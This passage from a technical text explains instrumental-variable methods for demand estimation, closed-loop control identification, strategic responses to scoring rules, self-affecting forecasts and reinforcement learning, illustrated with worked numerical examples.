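All these methods estimate the curve only where there are data. The theorems of Holovchak and colleagues cover treatment values that occur in the data, and Kato's reweighting can make a recorded tax level more common but cannot create a new one. A neural network will still produce an estimate for a price nobody has charged, but it depends on the network's design.

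Assumptions about the shape of demand can narrow the range of possible sales. Suppose the average quantity is 10 units, and expected sales are 8 at the highest price on record, which is 2 above average. A regulator is considering a price 4 above average. If demand never rises with the price and cannot be negative, expected sales at that price lie between 0 and 8. If demand is a straight line, they are 6. The records cannot be used to test the straight-line assumption at prices more than 2 above average.

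### Recovering the state of one market

In the linear market, a single day's price and quantity revealed a town's demand disturbance, since U = Q + P. Economists who study markets for branded goods use the same idea with curved demand. Let s be the share of potential buyers who purchase a good, and let x be a recorded feature that makes it more attractive. A common model is

ln(s / (1 - s)) = x - P + ξ,

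where ξ is the market's unobserved state, such as local tastes. Suppose x is 0 and the price is 1 in two towns. In the first town half the potential buyers purchase the good, so the left side is 0 and ξ is 1. In the second, only 20% do, and ξ is -0.39. If the price rises to 2 and ξ stays the same, the shares fall to 27% and 8%. The first town loses 23 percentage points and the second 12, although both follow the same equation.

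Steven Berry and Philip Haile showed in 2014 that analysts do not need to know the form of this equation in advance. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* restates what their result assumes about each market's responses. It must be possible to transform the share, given the price, so that changing the price does not change the transformed value in any market. Here the transformed value is ln(s / (1 - s)) + P, which equals x + ξ. Each unit of the feature x must also raise the transformed value by the same amount everywhere. Estimating the transformation from data requires an x that is as good as random, an instrument for the price, and a completeness condition.

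The assumption of equal responses implies that two towns with the same price, feature and share will react identically to any new price. A resort full of tourists and a town of pensioners might both have a share of 50% today and react very differently to a price rise, but the model would give them the same forecast. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* explains why forecasts for individual markets require such an assumption. To recover each market's outcome exactly, a method must use one formula, valid in every market, to calculate what would have happened from what the analyst observes.

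Analysts who have separate shares for different demographic groups don't need the special feature x if they assume that the differences between groups, after the transformation, are the same in every market. In the example, the gap between young and old buyers would have to be the same in the resort as in the pensioners' town.

Even when the demand model is wrong, the estimate should at least show no effect whenever the true effect is zero. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2023) start from this requirement in *Causal Interpretation of Structural IV Estimands*, and meeting it generally requires a condition they call strong exclusion. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* describes a remedy the same researchers recommend, which is to subtract from each instrument its average given the market's other recorded features. Mistakes in how those features enter the model then cannot be mistaken for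 effects of the price. But the subtraction discards some of the variation in the data that a model with a fully flexible curve may need to determine the curve at all.

### Can anything predict the residuals?

The instrument W can help to choose a causal curve f. If the curve and the instrument are both right, W should be useless for predicting Q - f(P). Checking forecasts on held-back days from the undisturbed market does not help with this choice, because that check favours the passive forecast.

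Li, Rudin and McCormick (2022) build on this idea in *Rethinking Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Models through Prediction Validity*. A model has prediction validity if machine learning cannot predict its error terms from the instrument any better than always predicting zero would. They use this criterion to check instruments and to develop new estimators, which they demonstrate on an example relevant to climate policy.

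Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, develop a formal test for linear models. They estimate 2SLS on one part of the data and train a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict the residuals from the instruments. They then re-estimate 2SLS on the remaining data and test whether the forest's predictions are positively correlated with the new residuals. Unlike the usual overidentification test, this works with a single instrument. 2SLS makes the residuals uncorrelated with W, but if demand is not linear, they may still be positive when W is near its average and negative at both extremes, a pattern the forest can detect.

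In simulations with 1,000 repetitions, the test rejected correct models about 5% of the time, as intended, when there were one or two instruments, but too often when there were many. A second version avoids this by testing every candidate slope separately, as the Anderson-Rubin test does, and rejecting the model only if it rejects every slope. No test was best at detecting all kinds of error, and all of them were poor at detecting one kind of curved relation.

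Scheidegger and colleagues also applied both versions to David Card's 1995 data on schooling and wages, where the instrument is whether a person grew up near a four-year college. The first-stage F was 13.26. With experience and its square among the controls, the standard version did not reject the model at the 5% level, but the version for weak instruments rejected every possible return to schooling. Without the squared term, both versions rejected. A rejection does not show whether the instrument is invalid or the equation has the wrong shape, but the change after dropping the squared term suggests that how experience enters the equation matters here.

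A wrong model can pass the test. In the earlier example where a higher raw-material price made buyers fear a shortage, 2SLS gave a slope of -0.4 instead of -1. The average of Q + 0.4P is the same at every value of W, so no machine-learning method could predict the residuals from W. The invalid instrument would therefore pass with any amount of data. With a valid instrument and completeness, the test can in principle detect any departure from a straight line. But the wavy demand curve from the start of this section would pass the same kind of check in any realistic sample, because it leaves an average residual of at most 0.0003.

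## How are instruments used when a controller or algorithm acts on its own predictions?

In the machine described earlier, a controller opens the coolant valve as the temperature rises. The equations are the same as for the market, Q = -P + U and P = 0.5Q + V, but Q is now the temperature and P the coolant flow. Because the controller responds to the random heating U, OLS estimates that coolant flow has an effect of 0 on temperature instead of -1, which would mislead an engineer designing a new controller.

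Engineers often have to estimate how a system behaves while its controller is running, which they call closed-loop identification. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) mentions machines that are unstable without control, and others where safety or cost rules out switching the controller off. Mercère (2013), in *Regression Techniques for Subspace-Based Black-Box State-Space System Identification*, adds that a factory may have to maintain product quality during the test.

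### Adding a known signal

An engineer can create an instrument instead of looking for one. Suppose a random number generator produces a signal r, and the engineer adds it to the valve setting:

P = 0.5Q + r + (the rest of V).

The signal is unrelated to the heating and affects the temperature only through the coolant, so it does the same job as the raw-material price in the market. The estimate is again the instrumental ratio,

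Cov(r,Q) / Cov(r,P) = -1.

An external reference, such as a target temperature that operators change from time to time, also works as an instrument if they don't change it in response to the disturbances.

An engineer who knows the controller's slope c can estimate the coolant's effect b by an indirect method. Regressing temperature on r gives the response of the whole loop, g = b/(1 - bc), which is -0.67 here. Solving for b gives b = g/(1 + gc), which is -1 when c is 0.5. If the engineer wrongly believed that c was 0.4, the estimate would be -0.91. The instrumental ratio avoids this error because it doesn't use c. Szentpéteri and Csáji (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables*, describe the indirect method for systems with many variables. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control*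 (2020) compares direct and indirect estimates for precision machines and finds that only the direct one is biased.

Most machines respond to an input over many time steps, so the engineer needs many instruments. The engineer can get them by simulating the whole control loop without noise, driven only by the reference signal, and using the simulated inputs and outputs as instruments for the recorded ones. *Instrumental Variables based DREM for Online Asymptotic Identification of Perturbed Linear Systems* (2023) does this because the actual input contains the same frequencies as the disturbance.

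In *Consistency Analysis of the Closed-loop SRIVC Estimator*, Pan, Welsh and colleagues (2021) study a version that updates the simulated model with each new estimate. They prove that this estimator is generally inconsistent if the controller acts continuously but the engineer has only sampled records, because the input between samples is unknown. A digital controller that holds the input constant between samples would solve this problem.

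Nonlinear machines are harder to estimate because the effect of the noise may depend on the signal. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) combines the known controller with the loop's estimated response to r. The accuracy of this method depends on how sharply that response curves and how much the loop amplifies noise, so a signal much stronger than the noise does not guarantee a good estimate.

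### When is a time delay enough?

Suppose coolant takes one time step to work:

Q_t = -P_{t-1} + U_t

P_t = 0.5Q_t + V_t.

The controller sets P_{t-1} before U_t occurs. If the heating in each step is independent of earlier heating, the two are uncorrelated, so OLS correctly gives -1.

The delay doesn't help if the heating persists. Suppose half of each step's heating carries over to the next on average, with the variances of U and V still 2 and 1. Flow then responds to earlier heating, which is correlated with the current heating. With unlimited data, the estimates of the coolant's effect are:

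| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| OLS | -0.77 |
| Q_{t-1} as the instrument for P_{t-1} | -0.45 |
| Q_{t-2} as the instrument for P_{t-1} | -2.20 |
| Injected signal r_{t-1} as the instrument | -1.00 |
| OLS with Q_{t-1} and P_{t-2} as additional variables | -1.00 |

Old temperatures fail as instruments because they depend on past heating, which is correlated with current heating. Using temperatures from one step earlier halves their covariance with the current heating but reduces their covariance with the flow even more, so the error grows. If heating were correlated only between consecutive steps, Q_{t-2} would be a valid instrument.

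Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations*, study systems without feedback whose sensors add random errors. They show that if these errors are independent over time, the previous reading is a valid instrument for the current one, and the estimation error shrinks with more data at the same rate as if the sensors were perfect. If a sensor's error persisted, both readings would contain it and the instrument would be invalid.

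The last row of the table uses a noise model instead of an instrument. Since U_{t-1} = Q_{t-1} + P_{t-2}, the two additional variables account for the heating that carries over. Only new heating remains, and it is unrelated to the explanatory variables in the regression. Mercère describes a more general version that estimates the new noise in one step and includes it as an explanatory variable in the next.

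Some outside variation is still necessary. If V were always zero, P_{t-1} would be exactly half of Q_{t-1}, and the regression could not separate their effects. Mercère therefore assumes an external signal that varies enough, even for methods that don't use it as an instrument.

### Predicting inputs that the controller has yet to choose

A predictive controller forecasts a machine's output for different sequences of future inputs, picks the sequence that best follows a target, applies its first input, and then repeats the process. Its forecasts must therefore be right for inputs it may choose, not just for those that past controllers chose in similar conditions. Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) makes these forecasts from stored records without first estimating a model of the machine.

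*Closed-loop Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Dinkla, Mulders and colleagues, 2024) explains how feedback biases these forecasts. Suppose the controller forecasts 20 steps ahead from recent data and the next 20 inputs. In the recorded data, the tenth input was partly a response to noise in the first nine steps, and the same noise affected the output at step 20. The method therefore attributes some of the noise's effect to the input.

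The closed-loop version forecasts only one step ahead, then uses the predicted output to forecast the next step. If the controller that produced the records did not react to an output within the same time step, none of the inputs in a one-step forecast could have responded to the noise in that forecast. Past inputs and outputs are then valid instruments. Since they are also the explanatory variables, the estimate is the same as OLS. The improvement therefore comes from forecasting one step at a time rather than from an outside source of variation.

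In simulations with 120 random noise sequences, the controllers drove a motor that turns two plates through flexible shafts. With 1,039 past data points, the median tracking error of ordinary DeePC was 26% above that of a controller that knew the machine exactly, while the closed-loop version's was 4% above. Compared with ordinary DeePC, the closed-loop version's performance also deteriorated 48% less as noise increased, and its tracking error was up to 49% lower with forecasts 100 steps long. Without noise, all three controllers performed identically.

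Removing the bias does not explain all of this. Dinkla and colleagues acknowledge that a one-step forecast also has fewer coefficients to estimate and makes better use of a short record. But the error in ordinary DeePC's estimated response to inputs no longer shrank noticeably after about 400 data points, as we would expect from bias. Its performance sometimes recovered for a while because large tracking errors made the controller move the inputs more, which produced more informative data.

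### Machines that are unstable without control

*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh, 2026) uses an injected signal for machines that may be unstable. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller or whether the machine would be stable without it.

In an unstable machine, the effects of old inputs grow over time. Take x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, where an input's effect on x doubles with every step. A regression of x on past inputs would have to estimate ever larger coefficients. But the equation can also be solved backwards:

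x_k = -u_k/2 - u_{k+1}/4 - u_{k+2}/8 - ...

These coefficients shrink quickly, and the sum is correct as long as the controller keeps x bounded. The later inputs are informative about x_k, although they do not cause it, because the controller has to cancel whatever x_k was.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore model the output as a weighted sum of past and future inputs. If Y contains the outputs, Φ the inputs and Φ_c the injected signals at the same times, the estimated weights are

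YΦ_c'(ΦΦ_c')⁻¹.

This is the matrix version of the instrumental ratio. Unlike future inputs, the future injected signals do not respond to noise. A standard algorithm can then turn the weights into an ordinary model that runs forwards in time.

They prove that the error shrinks as 1/√N for N observations, apart from logarithmic factors and the error from leaving out distant inputs. In a simulation with three unstable components, they used 25 past and 25 future inputs. At all four noise levels, their estimates had smaller errors than those from two alternatives, even though they gave the alternatives the correct number of components.

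The controller affects how much data the engineer needs. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight controllers on another unstable machine, and the error fell at the predicted rate with all of them. But estimation took far more data with a controller that barely kept the machine stable than with a good one. The injected signal kept circulating in the loop, which made it hard to separate the effects of inputs at different times, so the instrument, though valid, was weak.

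They also applied the model to records from a hair dryer and a CD player's arm, using least squares without the instrument. The results therefore support using past and future inputs, but do not show whether the injected signal removes bias on real machines.

### Applicants who respond to a scoring rule

People also respond to algorithms. If a university gives test scores more weight, applicants will spend more time preparing for tests. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) use this response to find out whether test scores affect later grades. Ordinary regression can't show this, because a student's background affects both.

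With one recorded feature, such as a test score, their model is

x = B + kθ

y = θ*x + O.

Here θ is the published weight on the score x, B is the score without extra effort, and k measures how much the score rises when the weight does. The later grade is y, the causal effect of the score on that grade is θ*, and O stands for other influences on the grade. Applicants' backgrounds make B and O correlated, so OLS is biased. If the university chooses θ independently of those backgrounds, the ratio Cov(θ,y)/Cov(θ,x) equals θ*. For example, if a higher weight raises test scores but not later grades, the scores have no causal effect on grades. With several features, the university must vary their weights separately.

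An earlier workshop version of *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* reports a simulation of admissions, using partly real data, in which test scores have no effect on college grades. OLS estimated that 100 extra test points raised college grades by about 0.1 grade points. The 2SLS estimate approached the true effect of zero over 5,000 rounds.

Exclusion, which Harris and colleagues say holds by design, holds only in their model. If studying for the test also teaches skills that improve grades but don't appear in any recorded feature, θ affects y through a second channel. Harris and colleagues discuss a rival model in which this happens, and suggest it may fit car insurance better because a pricing rule can make people drive more carefully in ways nobody records. Independence fails if students choose when to apply based on the rule. Their model also assumes the university sees everyone's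 later grades, but a real university sees only those of students who enrol.

Once the university knows θ*, it still has to choose which rule to publish. The rule that best predicts grades may give some weight to features that only reflect background, and the rule that encourages the most useful effort may be different again. Harris and colleagues show how the causal estimates help to find both rules. They also argue for using θ* itself on grounds of fairness. If the test doesn't affect grades and only some applicants can afford coaching, any weight on the test favours those applicants over others with the same prospects.

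### Forecasts that change what they predict

In the university example, old records contain several rules, so they may already contain an instrument. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, considers a forecaster whose records come from a time when nobody acted on the forecasts. The next outcome is

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε,

where μ(H) is the part that the history H predicts, A is the action people take because of the forecast, and ε is noise. In finance, Y might be tomorrow's return and A the amount that funds buy today. In the records A is always zero, so every value of β fits them equally well. But β affects the forecast's accuracy once people act on it.

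Suppose μ(H) = H, where H has variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. In the records, a forecast equal to H has an average squared error of 0.25. If people then take an action equal to the forecast, the average squared error becomes β² + 0.25, which is 0.25 if β is 0 and 1.25 if β is -1. No amount of old data can show which value of β is right.

Schmitt also proves that acting on forecasts can reverse their ranking. Suppose a forecast of cH leads to trades that push the outcome the other way:

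Y = H - γαcH + ε.

The share of capital that follows the forecast is α, and γ measures how strongly the market reacts. The average squared error is (c(1 + γα) - 1)² plus the noise variance. The table compares a forecast of H with a cautious forecast of 0.25H, each evaluated in the market that its own followers create. The noise variance is again 0.25.

| γα | Error of forecast H | Error of forecast 0.25H | Best forecast |
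|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | H |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63H |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.50H |
| 1.35 | 2.07 | 0.42 | 0.43H |

The cautious forecast has the smaller error once γα exceeds 0.6, which for γ = 1.35 means once more than about 44% of capital follows the forecast. The last column follows from the same formula. A forecaster who knows γα can choose c = 1/(1 + γα), which accounts for the effect of the trades and brings the error back to 0.25.

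To learn β, the forecaster needs data in which the action varies for reasons unrelated to the noise. Schmitt suggests randomising the size or timing of some trades, or introducing a model in stages. He proves that the error in the estimated risk is bounded by a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Although he describes the actions as "randomized or instrumented", the theorem uses OLS and assumes the action is unrelated to the noise. If traders also reacted to news missing from the records, OLS would be biased, and the forecaster would have to use the random part of the trades as an instrument.

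The theorem also assumes that the effect of trades is linear, but Schmitt notes that price impact tends to grow with the square root of a trade's size. A trade 100 times as large then moves the price only 10 times as far, so extrapolating linearly from the small trade would overstate the effect of the large one tenfold.

### Instruments in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that bring high rewards over time. Many methods estimate the value of each state, which is the expected total reward from that state onward. In 1996 Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto showed that a common way of estimating these values is an instrumental-variable regression.

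Imagine a game in which a coin toss sends the player from the start either to a room that pays 2 or straight to the exit. The room is worth 2 and the start is worth 1. Suppose the program represents value as w times a feature φ, which is 1 at the start, 2 in the room and 0 at the exit, so the correct w is 1. On each move, the reward should equal the drop in value, apart from chance:

reward = w(φ - φ_next) + disturbance.

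The coin toss determines φ_next and is also the disturbance, so the explanatory variable φ - φ_next is endogenous. OLS gives w = 0.67. The current feature φ is a valid instrument because it is settled before the toss, and it gives the correct answer:

w = average of (φ × reward) / average of (φ × (φ - φ_next)) = 1.

This instrument comes from the order of events, as in one-step prediction, and needs no experiment. But it only estimates how well the program will do if it keeps playing as it does now.

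An algorithm may need an instrument to learn a better decision policy from past records. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of a program that sets air fares. Fares and ticket sales both rise during holidays, so if the records do not identify holidays, the program may estimate that higher fares increase sales. Fuel prices can serve as the instrument because they change fares without changing how many people want to fly.

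### What does deliberate variation cost?

Deliberate variation makes a system perform worse during the test. In the coolant machine without a delay, an injected signal of variance s adds s/2.25 to the variance of the temperature. After n observations, the standard error of the coolant's effect is 1.5√(2/(ns)), and the total added squared deviation is ns/2.25. Both the precision and the total added deviation therefore depend only on the product ns.

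To reach a standard error of 0.1, the engineer can use a signal of variance 0.5 for 900 observations or one of variance 0.02 for 22,500. The total squared deviation is 200 either way, as much as the machine would produce in 180 observations without the signal if the rest of V has variance 0.5. The weaker signal is better if a single large deviation could cause damage, and the stronger one is better if the machine might wear or change during a long test.

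Safety rules can also invalidate the instrument. If operators switch the signal off whenever the machine gets hot, the signal that reaches the valve depends on the heating. The planned signal is still random, so the engineer should record it and use it as the instrument, including for the steps when operators cancelled it. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise but avoids the bias.

Experiments on people can harm those who didn't choose to take part. Applicants in one round may lose a place because of a randomly chosen weight, and others may waste months on a test that does not matter. In the workshop version of their paper, Harris and colleagues concede that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest keeping the variation to an acceptable level. But smaller variation makes a weaker instrument, so more rounds of applicants must face random rules. A university that has already changed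 its weights for unrelated reasons should analyse those changes first.

A fund that randomises its own trades can measure how prices respond to them. Even if this experiment is cheap and harmless, it can't show what will happen when many other funds adopt similar models, because the share of capital following the forecast hardly changes during the test. Schmitt cites August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies lost money at the same time. He recommends simulating wider adoption, but the simulation requires assumptions about how the other funds will react.
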